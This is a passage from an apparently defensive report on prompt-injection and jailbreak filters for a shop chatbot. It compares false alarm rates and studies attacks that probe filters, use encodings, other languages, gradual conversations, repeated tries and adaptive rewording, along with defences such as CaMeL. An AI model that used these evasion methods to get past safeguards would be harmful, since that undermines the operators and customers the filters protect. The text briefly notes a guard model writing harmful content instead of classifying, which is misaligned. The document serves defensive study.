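| Attacks caught | 47.5 | 35 |
| Attacks missed | 2.5 | 15 |
| Harmless messages flagged | about 1,000 | about 100 |
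| Total alarms | about 1,047 | about 135 |
| Precision | about 4.5% | about 26% |

If an employee spent two minutes on each alarm, the strict filter would create about 35 hours of work a day and the lenient one about four and a half.

The strict filter catches 12.5 more attacks a day and blocks about 900 more harmless messages, or 72 for each extra attack caught. At an assumed cost of $180 per missed attack, the strict filter would be worth choosing only if each wrongly blocked message cost the shop less than $2.50. The actual break-even figure is lower, because the model resists some attacks that a filter misses. For a chatbot that can give away customers' accounts, a missed attack could cost far more than $180, and the strict filter might be the better choice.

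Test results can hide this problem because test sets often contain far too many attacks. Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, used equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts. On such a test set, the strict filter would have a precision of about 99%. Shire and Kim calculated that their best classifier's precision would fall from 89% with nine harmless messages for every attack to 7% with 999. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) makes the same point about filters that check every tool result, where harmless results also far outnumber attacks, and recommends comparing detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

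A low false positive rate is worthless if the filter catches nothing. Neves and colleagues compared eight filters on 200 unfamiliar prompts. The filter with the lowest false positive rate (1%) missed every harmful prompt, while the one with the highest (87%) caught them all.

### One threshold, three kinds of attack

Ahmed and colleagues tested their main classifier on three families of attack that were not in its training data. One adds meaningless characters to a harmful request, one encodes the request, and one surrounds it with harmless-looking material, such as a research scenario.

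| Attack family | Examples | Average score | Caught at threshold 0.25 | Caught at threshold 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless characters | 60 | 0.79 | 60 | 60 |
| Encoded text | 100 | 0.63 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless-looking material | 60 | 0.05 | 0 | 60 |

The classifier did well on encoded text only because another part of the filter decoded it first. Without that step, it caught 7%.

The paper reports that the lower threshold of 0.03 caused no false alarms among 2,000 harmless messages, but this conflicts with its other results. Its accuracy and precision figures at a threshold of 0.25 imply that the same classifier wrongly flagged roughly 105 to 125 of those messages, or 5% to 6%. Any message that scores at least 0.25 also scores at least 0.03, so lowering the threshold can't remove a false alarm. The scores for the third family are also inconsistent, because most were supposedly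 between 0.019 and 0.023, too low for a threshold of 0.03 to catch.

The share of harmless messages that the lower threshold would wrongly flag is therefore unknown. If the figures at 0.25 are right, it is at least 5%, or about 5,000 messages a day at the shop with 100,000 messages. The experiment is still a useful warning that a filter can have a high overall detection rate yet miss an entire family of attacks.

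Ahmed and colleagues suggest using the lower threshold only for messages with signs of the third family, such as a mention of research or education. This would cause fewer false alarms overall, but students and researchers would get more than their share of them.

### Harmless messages that resemble attacks

To look more closely at false alarms, Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless messages about security, system prompts and related subjects. They took some from public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, and wrote others to be especially difficult. The last filter in the table is the best of three they trained. They used the four ready-made classifiers at their default settings.

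| Filter | Attacks caught in the ordinary test | Harmless security-related messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word and pattern rules | 3.5% | 22.9% |
| PromptGuard 2 (Meta) | 36.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B (Meta) | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% |
| Shire and Kim's best classifier | over 98% | 38.3% |

Shire and Kim's best classifier flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless messages, but 31% of harmless security-related messages from public collections. A simpler classifier scored a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist attacks at 0.85. Shire and Kim chose these subjects to provoke errors, so a camping shop would see fewer errors.

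Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. In one training run of the best classifier, 32% of the harmless security-related messages scored 0.9 or higher, as high as a real attack might score. No threshold reduced false alarms on the public messages to 10% while keeping overall performance high.

Extra training reduced false alarms only on messages similar to the new examples. After the team added 419 harmless examples resembling the difficult messages it had written, the false alarm rate on those messages fell from 48% to 0.1%. On messages from the public collections, the rate barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. A vendor could truthfully report the first improvement even if its clients' customers noticed no difference.

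Filters that read internal signals can have the same weakness. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that a standard probe flagged a median of 80% of conversations even after the researchers removed the attack. Better training examples reduced this to 17% in applications included in the probe's training data.

A filter's false positive rate therefore applies only to the set of messages it was tested on. Llama Guard 3-1B flagged 18% of Shire and Kim's difficult messages, but 6.4% of the harmless medical questions in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026). Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1.3% of the same medical questions. Both filters blocked more than 98% of the harmful medical questions, so Llama Guard's extra false alarms brought little benefit there. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates of only 0.1% for the newer Llama Guard 4, 0.6%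 for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service on another harmless set.

The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the customer needed. When a chatbot itself refuses a request, the customer can sometimes explain and get an answer, but Shire and Kim point out that a message blocked by an input filter never reaches the model. A person who asks about a medicine may get no help. A camping shop's customer could be refused repeatedly for asking whether a gas canister might explode in a hot car, because each rewording is about the same danger. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) adds that false alarms make people trust the safeguard less.

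Tarnfield can test how a filter would affect its customers by running it for a few weeks without blocking anything. Anthropic's trial on real traffic worked this way. Employees could then read the flagged messages and adjust the threshold, or choose another filter, before it refuses any customers. Tarnfield should also give customers a way to reach a person, since some errors will remain.

### Languages and dialects

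*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available filters in eleven languages. The tests used harmless messages that resemble hate speech, such as one that quotes an insult to object to it, and hateful messages without slurs or swear words. The table gives results for three of the filters in four languages. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are language models trained to judge messages.

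| Language | Keyword list: harmless flagged | Keyword list: hateful missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 61% | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| French | 21% | 74% | 30% | 12% | 63% | 5% |
| Arabic | 4% | 100% | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% | 100% | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

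The keyword list flagged none of Hindi speakers' harmless messages because it matched nothing they wrote. A vendor that reported only false alarms could therefore present the list as perfectly fair to them. A buyer needs the rates of both false alarms and missed harmful messages for every language its customers use.

These figures overstate the errors in ordinary customer service. The test messages were deliberately difficult, and the two judges were designed to assess requests to a chatbot, not to detect hate speech. But a customer who quotes a courier's insult in a complaint is writing a message much like those in the test. Two of the three authors work for a content moderation company.

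Filters can also treat dialects of English differently. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and others, in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. This was partly because of how people had labelled the training examples. They marked fewer of these tweets as offensive when they knew the likely dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that one filter for image generators flagged harmless requests in African American English, while another, OpenAI's moderation service, missed harmful ones.

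Changing the threshold for one group reduces one type of error but increases the other. A higher threshold would block fewer harmless messages from speakers of a dialect, but would also let through more abuse aimed at them. The filter needs better training examples, labelled by people who speak the language or dialect. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, if the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 test messages per language are enough to detect a ten-percentage-point gap in error rates, and about 800 are needed to detect a five-point gap.

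### Provoking false alarms on purpose

An attacker can also use a filter to block other people's requests. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed that adding about 30 characters of seemingly harmless text to a user's requests made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of them. An automatic search found the text using the filter's internal values, which anyone can download. The attacker would have to get the text into the template that the victim's software adds to each request, either through a flaw in the software or by persuading the victim to install a tampered template. The victim would then see repeated refusals with no obvious cause.

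Tarnfield's template is harder to reach because it is on the vendor's server. But if the vendor began filtering retrieved text and blocked the whole conversation after an alarm, a competitor could post a review containing an obvious attack, and every customer whose question retrieved that review would be refused. The server can avoid this by leaving out the flagged review and continuing with the rest of the context.

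Attackers can exploit automatic penalties in a similar way. If Tarnfield suspended customers whose emails set off the filter, an attacker could send a suspicious email under Ruth's name and lock her out of her account. The shop should not penalize anyone based on a sender's name it hasn't verified.

*From Shield to Target* (2026) describes another attack on judges that write out their reasoning. The attacker writes text that makes the judge reason for much longer than usual, which delays the service and raises its cost. Limiting the length of the reasoning contains the damage, but the company must also decide what happens when a check reaches the limit. Letting the message through unchecked gives the attacker a way past the filter, while blocking it means also refusing some honest customers with long or complicated messages. In such cases, Tarnfield could let the chatbot answer general questions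 but keep the order lookup and refund tools off until an employee has read the message.

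## How do attackers find what a filter misses?

An attacker can find a filter's gaps by sending it messages and noting which ones get through. Spammers did this long before chatbots, and researchers showed in 2005 that a few thousand test messages were enough to defeat a spam filter. AI filters reveal their gaps in the same way. A test with a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter will stop someone who keeps revising their attacks. Some developers now test their own filters against simulated attackers that make such revisions, but in two papers from 2026, several of these attackers were too weak for the tests to prove much.

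### What each answer gives away

Suppose a visitor wants to get a forbidden request past Tarnfield's input filter. They send it, get a refusal, reword it and try again. Each answer shows whether the message fell above or below the filter's threshold. If two nearly identical messages get different answers, the visitor knows which words made the difference.

A filter that shows its score tells an attacker more than one that only shows whether a message was blocked. An attacker who sees the score fall from 0.9 to 0.7 knows that the new wording helped, even though the filter blocked both versions. An error message that names the rule or category also narrows the search. The vendor can prevent this by keeping scores and reasons in its own logs and giving every blocked visitor the same short refusal, but then honest customers don't learn what went wrong either.

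Hiding the score gives little protection if the vendor uses a filter that anyone can download, such as Meta's Prompt Guard or Llama Guard. An attacker who guesses which filter it is can run their own copy, read every score and test thousands of messages before sending any to Tarnfield. Further training on private examples changes the vendor's version, but the public one may still help the attacker predict what it misses.

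### Harmless words in spam

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) trained two common types of spam filter on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled. Both types give each word a weight, which is positive if the word suggests spam and negative if it suggests ordinary mail. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the email if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer can therefore leave the advertisement unchanged and add words with negative weights until the total drops below the threshold.

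The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attacker's method | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Guess useful words from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Test words and keep the first that help | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Test words and keep the best | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

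The guesses came from comparing public spam with other public text, such as news articles. The figures are for the text that worked best against each filter, and a real spammer wouldn't know in advance which text that would be. Still, the figures show that an attacker can make progress without sending the filter anything.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam in ordinary use, but it was easier to defeat once the attacker could test words, because it gave some words very large weights. A buyer who compared the filters only on accuracy in ordinary use would have picked the more vulnerable one.

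Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* proves that an attacker can get past a spam filter that adds up word weights by learning only whether it blocks each test message. Starting from one blocked message and one that passes, the attacker can always find a version of the spam that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages needed stays manageable even when the filter knows many words. The proof doesn't directly apply to modern filters. Some also add up weighted numbers, but those numbers represent the meaning of a whole message, and an attacker can't change them one at a time.

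Giving some wrong answers on purpose doesn't solve the problem. Lowd and Meek point out that an attacker can average out random errors by sending more tests, while the errors let through spam and block real mail. It is more effective to make an attack take more tests than it is worth. In their example, a spammer with 10 million emails to send can justify 100,000 tests, but 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. By the same reasoning, a filter that one vendor uses for thousands of shops is worth much more effort to attack than a filter that only Tarnfield uses.

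Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, which was frequent retraining. Before retraining, attacks that used test messages got between 63% and almost 100% of previously blocked spam past the filters. After retraining on examples of the attacks, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. However, the retest used the same word lists as the retraining. The defence works only if the filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek assumed but did not test.

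### Scores in Proofpoint's email headers

Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial email filter, had a similar weakness. It wrote its spam scores into email headers, the technical lines that most readers never see. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), anyone who collected these scores could build a copy of the filter and use it to write emails that would score better. AVID (2023), a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, traces the finding to a talk at the 2019 DerbyCon security conference.

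Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how the scores could reach outsiders. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the customer's mail server could return the email with the score still attached. Proofpoint recommended checking that the recipient exists before passing an email on, which prevents these returns. Customers could also turn off the score header, but they would then no longer see the scores in their other software. Customers had to change these settings themselves, so any who missed the advisory could have remained exposed.

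Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It argued that the copied score was an intermediate result that didn't block spam by itself, and that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also used a newer component that scored emails separately for each recipient, so scores collected at one address would be a poor guide to scores at another. These objections are reasonable, and the frequent updates resemble the retraining that Lowd and Meek recommended. But Proofpoint was defending its own product, and its advisory contains no measurements of how quickly a copy became useless.

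### Three design faults that cause misses

A filter may miss an attack that differs too much from its training examples. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public collections of attacks and harmless messages and trained a probe on them. In the usual test, which holds back some messages from each collection, the probe ranked an attack above a harmless message 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held back a whole collection at a time, the figure fell to 91.2%.

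One likely reason is that the probe had partly learned to recognise the collections. Many contain only attacks or only harmless messages, so knowing which collection a message came from is often enough to classify it. A second classifier correctly identified a message's collection 96.6% of the time. Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. Results also depend on which attacks a test uses. A ProtectAI filter that did well in Shire and Kim's ordinary test caught only 8% of indirect injections in Fomin's.

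*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found a larger drop. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts posed as business or research requests, so they may have been harder as well as newer. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, at 6.5 percentage points, but it sometimes wrote harmful content itself instead of classifying the prompt. The fix is to keep adding new kinds of attack to the training data and to test on sources the filter has never seen.

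The filter and the model may also read different text. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), Llama Guard blocked 72 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests but only 12 when the same requests were encoded, though a capable model can decode them. In *GuardrailAgent*, the newer Llama Guard 4 caught every encoded request, while Prompt Guard and OpenAI's moderation service caught none. The language of a request can have the same effect. In *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Prompt Guard let through all 315 harmful requests in Bengali. According to Fomin, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard can't process the tool descriptions that the model receives. Eurostar's filter checked only the newest message, so it missed other text that the model read.

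To fix this, the server can convert each message to one standard form and give that form to both the filter and the model. If the filter can't process something, such as an unfamiliar encoding, the server shouldn't pass it to the model unchecked. A customer who writes in Bengali still deserves an answer, so the vendor needs a filter that works in Bengali or an employee who can read it.

The third fault is to check messages one at a time when their meaning is spread over several. A visitor might ask Tarnfield whether the chatbot can refund a different card, then give an order number, and then a card number. No message looks suspicious alone. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama Guard 600 messages from conversations that approach a harmful goal gradually, and it let through 99.8% of them. Not all of these messages were dangerous, since the model gave a harmful reply to only 23% without a filter.

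A filter that reads the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, can catch more of these attacks. But it has to process more text at every turn, and one odd remark early on may keep causing false alarms. In the Tarnfield example, a login check on the order would stop the refund with either kind of filter.

### What 300 tries can achieve

An attacker may need only one success, so even a filter that stops 99% of attacks can fail against repeated tries. If each try has a 1% chance of passing and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 95% for 300 tries. A script sending one message a second could make those 300 tries in five minutes.

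The table shows how some changes would affect this result. The limits are invented for illustration.

| Arrangement | Tries available | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 300 | 95% |
| Better filter that passes only 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| Ten tries a day for each account | 10 per account on the first day | 10% |
| Suspension after three blocked messages | 3 per account | 3% |
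| Linked accounts, all stopped after 30 blocked messages | 30 in total | 26% |

A rate limit mostly just delays an attacker. If each account gets ten tries a day, an attacker needs 30 days to make 300 tries with one account, but only one day with 30 accounts. The delay is useful only if someone reads the logs or updates the filter in the meantime.

If Tarnfield suspends an account after three blocked messages, the attacker needs about 100 accounts for a 95% chance of getting a message past the filter. This is a small obstacle if accounts are free. If Tarnfield also limits the refund tool to customers who have completed a purchase, and the cheapest purchase is $20, those accounts would cost the attacker about $2,000. That is too much to spend on one $180 refund, but not on an attack that can be repeated on many orders once it works.

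Linking accounts limits an attacker's total number of tries. The server might link accounts that share a payment card or a device, or that send slight variations of one message. These limits also affect honest customers, such as a family that shares a card or someone who keeps rewording a question about a gas canister, so turning off the tools is safer than closing the accounts.

Real attempts are not independent, so 95% is only a rough guide. If an attacker sends the same message 300 times, a classifier will normally give the same verdict every time. Trying again helps when the attacker changes the wording or when the system's answers vary by chance.

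In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how repeating an attack affected its success against an AI agent that used an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hidden instructions to carry out five different tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one try, and 80% with 25 tries. Some of the tasks were much harder than others, and repetition helped less with those. This kept the average at 80%, whereas 25 independent tries with a 57% chance each would almost always succeed at least once.

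Attackers can gain more by learning from earlier attempts than by repeating the same attack. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks specifically for this model, the success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81% for the best new one. They tested the attacks on tasks they hadn't used to develop them, so the increase didn't just come from practising on the test examples.

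Attackers can also practise on other systems. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Both CAISI studies tested models, not separate filters, but an attacker could practise on another shop that uses the same vendor's filter. Tarnfield's logs would then show only the final, successful message, and the attacker would never trigger Tarnfield's own limits.

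A message that passes the filter still has to get the model to follow it. If the filter passes 1% of an attacker's messages and the model independently follows 2% of those, an attacker who makes 300 tries has only about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once. The two chances may be linked, though, because wording that hides a request from the filter can also make it harder for the model to follow.

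### How hard do developers attack their own filters?

A fixed test set overstates protection because its attacks don't adapt to the filter. Developers can also train on published attacks, so a good score may show only that the filter recognises those attacks. *SoK* (2025), a review of filters against jailbreaks, notes that tests often fail to reflect the conditions in which companies use them. Fomin cites a 2025 study in which attackers who adapted got past twelve recent defences. Fomin's method of holding back whole collections for testing doesn't measure how well a filter withstands such attackers either, as the paper acknowledges.

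Zhang and colleagues tested their filter, SelfGrader, against attacks that change. SelfGrader has a language model rate how harmful a message is from 0 to 100, and separately how harmless it is. It uses the probability the model gives to each number, rather than a written verdict, and combines the two ratings into one score.

Three automated attack programs each worked on 100 harmful requests and revised their prompts in response to feedback. The table gives the share that passed each filter and the share that also got a harmful answer from the protected model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

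| Filter | TAP: passed | TAP: succeeded | LLM-Fuzzer: passed | LLM-Fuzzer: succeeded | X-Teaming: passed | X-Teaming: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14% | – | 49% | – | 91% |
| Prompt Guard | 93% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard, input only | 46% | 14% | 56% | 38% | 81% | 77% |
| SelfGrader | 20% | 6% | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

TAP's attacks succeeded 14% of the time with or without Prompt Guard. But Prompt Guard stopped every attack from the other two programs, so its average was better than Llama Guard's. A company that had tested it only with LLM-Fuzzer would have mistakenly concluded that it stops all attacks. Prompt Guard wrongly blocked 0.9% of harmless messages, compared with 1.9% for SelfGrader.

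Some of Prompt Guard's other results in the paper are hard to trust. It let through 0% of the 600 messages from gradual conversations when the protected model was Llama-3 but 100% when it was Qwen2.5. According to the paper, the messages were the same in both cases, and Prompt Guard doesn't use the protected model, so the figures should have matched.

SelfGrader uses the protected model by default, so its quality can change with that model. It let through 1.3% of 1,000 handwritten jailbreaks with Llama-3 but 55.2% with the older Vicuna-13B. The attackers it was tested against were also fairly weak. TAP used Vicuna-13B to write its prompts, and LLM-Fuzzer used GPT-3.5 and could make at most 200 queries per target.

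In another test, the team searched for an ending that would make each filter approve a message, and added it to the handwritten jailbreaks. Llama Guard then let through 47.1% of them, down from 56.2% without the ending, and SelfGrader let through none, down from 1.3%. The researchers suggest that the long instructions around the message weakened the ending's effect. If so, the search didn't properly target the complete filter, and the result is weak evidence of how SelfGrader would fare against a search that did.

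The tests in *GuardrailAgent* have a similar problem. This filter compares each message with about 2,400 known jailbreaks and with summaries of 30 research papers on attacks, and it checks the model's replies. When it misses a prompt but catches the reply, it adds the prompt to its collection. Starting with an empty collection, it detected 80% of attacks after about 90 examples. With full collections, it detected 93.9% of attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. The team chose weak models to protect so that the filter would have to stop most of the attacks.

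To simulate an attacker who adapts, the team had GPT-4o-mini replace words in each prompt with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping once the prompt no longer resembled known jailbreaks. Of 1,440 prompts, 16.1% got past the comparison with known jailbreaks, 3.3% got past the whole input check, and 1.4% produced a harmful reply. Without rewording, more prompts had succeeded, with 6.9% getting past the input check and 4.9% producing a harmful reply.

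The rewording made the attack less than a third as successful. A real attacker would notice this and send the original prompts, so the true success rate for an attacker who can adapt is at least 4.9%. The simulated attacker tried only to avoid resembling known jailbreaks, not to get past the filter's other check or keep the request effective. The programs that revised their prompts to suit the protected model were harder to stop. GuardrailAgent caught 70% to 91% of attacks from two of these programs, but all attacks that used either of two well-known fixed templates.

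Both teams deserve credit for testing and publishing more than a fixed list, but neither shows what a determined attacker who fully understood the filter could do. Developers have little incentive to find out, because a weak simulated attacker makes their filter look better. Buyers can check whether the adaptive attack worked better than the unmodified one. If it didn't, the test didn't simulate an attacker who learns.

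A more convincing test would use people who didn't build the filter. They would see its verdicts and revise their attacks against the whole system, and the results would list successes by number of tries. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic came closer by having testers look for gaps and reporting how many they found per attempt. Tarnfield's vendor could ask for such results for the version and settings it uses, and have the test repeated after each major update.

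## Which defences work, and how well?

Ordinary checks in the software around the model are the most dependable defence, because they still work after an attacker has fooled the model. Training, prompt wording and filters make the model harder to fool, but in tests, attackers who adapted their methods got past most of these defences, sometimes only after hundreds of attempts. Some newer designs keep text from untrusted sources away from the part of the system that decides what to do. These designs can offer stronger guarantees, but they often make the system much less useful. In one demanding benchmark, CaMeL, a leading design, stopped every attack but completed none of its users' tasks.

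### Controls that hold when the model is fooled

A login check on refunds would still work even if an attacker could choose every word that Tarnfield's model writes, because the check doesn't depend on the model. For this reason, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider checks in the application's own code the most important protection.

Restricting a tool's inputs limits what an attacker can do with it. Tarnfield's refund tool currently accepts an order number and an amount. In a narrower version, the model could only select an item from the logged-in customer's orders, and the server would look up the price and refund it to the card used for the purchase. An attacker could then claim refunds only for items they had bought. Customers whose cards had expired would have to ask an employee for a refund.

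Keeping the conversation history on the server and showing web code in replies as plain text, both repairs from earlier sections, pass the same test. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend blocking all outgoing connections by default and allowing only those the product needs. A tool then can't reach an internal administration page even if the application's own address check is faulty.

These controls enforce only the rules that someone has written. They won't catch a dishonest customer or correct a chatbot that misstates the returns policy.

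Human approval covers some of the remaining cases, since an employee can refuse a refund that every automatic rule allows. The approval screen has to show the order, the amount and the destination card from Tarnfield's server records. If it shows the chatbot's summary instead, an attacker who has fooled the chatbot also controls what the employee reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) warns that approval requests tire people and give attackers a human to target. Tarnfield should therefore ask for approval only where a mistake is expensive or hard to undo, such as a refund over $200 or to a new card.

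### Keeping the reader apart from the tools

In 2023, Willison proposed a more thorough separation called the dual-model pattern. A privileged model receives only the trusted user's request and selects which tools to use, while a quarantined model with no tools processes untrusted text. Ordinary software passes values between them without exposing the privileged model to the untrusted text.

Suppose an employee asks Tarnfield's help-desk chatbot to find the order that a new email is about and send a reply. The privileged model receives only this request and plans the steps: get the order number from the email, look up the order, write the reply and send it. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a number. If the email also contains an instruction to issue a refund, the system doesn't issue one, because the plan has no refund step and the quarantined model can't call tools.

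The reply can still leak private information. The quarantined model needs both the email and the order to write it, so a hostile email could get it to include the customer's home address. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply and the plan then sends it. The notes reach the attacker even though the attacker has added no step to the plan.

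CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, closes this gap by tagging data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Separate software, called an interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags each value with its source and who may read it, and checks the tags against a policy before each call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby and colleagues, gives the example of a recipient's address that the quarantined model took from an untrusted email. The address stays marked as untrusted wherever the program uses it, so a policy can refuse to send anything there.

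At Tarnfield, the reply would inherit a "private" tag from the order. The policy could then let the reply go only to the email address on the customer's account, whatever the sender asked for. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a computer-checked proof that, in its own example, the tagged version never sends the notes, however the quarantined model behaves.

Real software can fall short of such a proof. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) discusses two gaps that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined it, for example when the program changes a setting only if an email contains a certain word. CaMeL also retries after a failure, and the pattern of failures can reveal information. Narisetty and colleagues add that CaMeL's designers never meant it to stop misleading text. A review that falsely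 promises free replacement poles could still end up in an authorised reply.

Some products use the name for a weaker arrangement. *ORBIT* (2026) describes one version, in which the quarantined model summarises each tool result and the acting model reads the summary. The quarantined model is told not to repeat web addresses or anything that looks like an instruction, but a stranger's text still influences what the acting model reads. A buyer should ask whether the acting model receives free text or only fixed kinds of value, such as an order number.

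### What the separation costs

Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks, including email and banking tasks. With CaMeL, a model completed 77% of tasks with no successful attack of the kinds CaMeL was designed to stop, while the same model completed 84% without it. CaMeL increased input tokens to about 2.8 times and output tokens to about 2.7 times what the model used without it.

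Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo overstates how well such designs work, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. They wrote 60 harder tasks, a third of them about shopping. In each, the agent has to adapt to what it finds and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside text, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. They then planted hostile instructions in 560 test cases. The table gives some of the results with GPT-4o.

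| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% | 38% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63% | 31% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 55% | 28% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Filter | 60% | 27% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 10% | 2% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 0% | 1% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls by rules written for the task | 7% | 2% |
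| DRIFT | Checks actions against a plan, which can change | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | Separates reading from acting | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL failed every task because it writes the whole program before reading anything. The benchmark is close to a worst case for CaMeL, since Li and colleagues built every task to require replanning. They also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, because such questions stopped tasks, so the results don't cover human approval. Tarnfield's refunds follow the same few steps every time and would suit CaMeL much better than an open-ended request to do whatever an email asks.

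*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on easier tasks and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced usefulness the most when nobody was attacking. *Twin Agent* (2026) adds that designs like CaMeL often need heavily engineered workflows or policies written for each task. A small shop would depend on its vendor for these.

Running two models also takes time. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimated that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds with the models of the day. In its internal tests, reusing safe plans and replacing some model calls with ordinary code cut delay and token use by up to half. For example, Tarnfield's order numbers have a fixed format, so a simple program could find them in an email without any risk of following the email's instructions.

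### Training, prompt wording and marked text

In the AgentDyn results, repeating the user's request and marking outside text barely reduced usefulness, but most of the attacks still worked. Training can be much more effective. Attacks on Peng and colleagues' method succeeded 9.0% of the time. They trained a separate attacker against each defended model and gave every defence the same 19,000 or so training examples. With a more usual form of training, which gives one score to the whole reply, the attacker still succeeded on 61.2% of examples.

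The trained model remained useful, matching the original's average score across seven tests. But Peng and colleagues examined 46 mathematics problems that only the original model had solved, and found that in 20 of them the trained model had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer.

The 9.0% applies to instructions that change what a model writes. For tool use, Peng and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time, so it is unknown how often adaptive attacks would succeed. The method doesn't protect against a hostile user, and it relies on the application to mark untrusted text correctly. Peng and colleagues advise combining it with filters, monitoring and limits on tools.

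Few website owners can train a model, so Kaya and colleagues built two prototype defences for the plugins they studied. One finds the parts of a web page that customers wrote. It groups text by its position in the page's structure and asks an LLM to look for signs of customer writing, such as user names, dates and comment threads. It then marks the whole section containing those signs so that the owner can exclude it from the content stored for the chatbot.

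This prototype found all the right sections on three pages from each of ten real shops, and wrongly marked only one other section. It cost about $0.05 a page, so a shop with 200 product pages would pay around $10. If the plugin then leaves those sections out, a hostile review in them never reaches the chatbot. However, the team tested only ordinary pages, and an attacker might write a review to mislead the LLM that sorts the sections.

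The second prototype has an LLM rewrite the instructions that tell the chatbot when to use each tool. The rewritten instructions include general warnings against obeying outside orders and specific limits, such as a fixed list of channels for notifications. Attack success rates fell by between 40% and 75%. If that is a relative drop, an attack that worked 37% of the time would still work 9% to 22% of the time. The rewrite is an easy improvement for a notification tool, but too weak to protect a tool that issues refunds.

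### A test of three layers

In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026; not the Reflex-Guard team) tested how well such measures work together. The first layer checks the user's message with pattern matching and a classifier. The second labels each text by source, tells the model which sources take priority, and scans retrieved documents for known attack phrases. The third checks the reply for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's usual manner.

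The study tested a simulated support chatbot on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions. The figures are averages for the three models.

| Layers in use | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless messages blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Context | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output | 38.6% | 6.7% |
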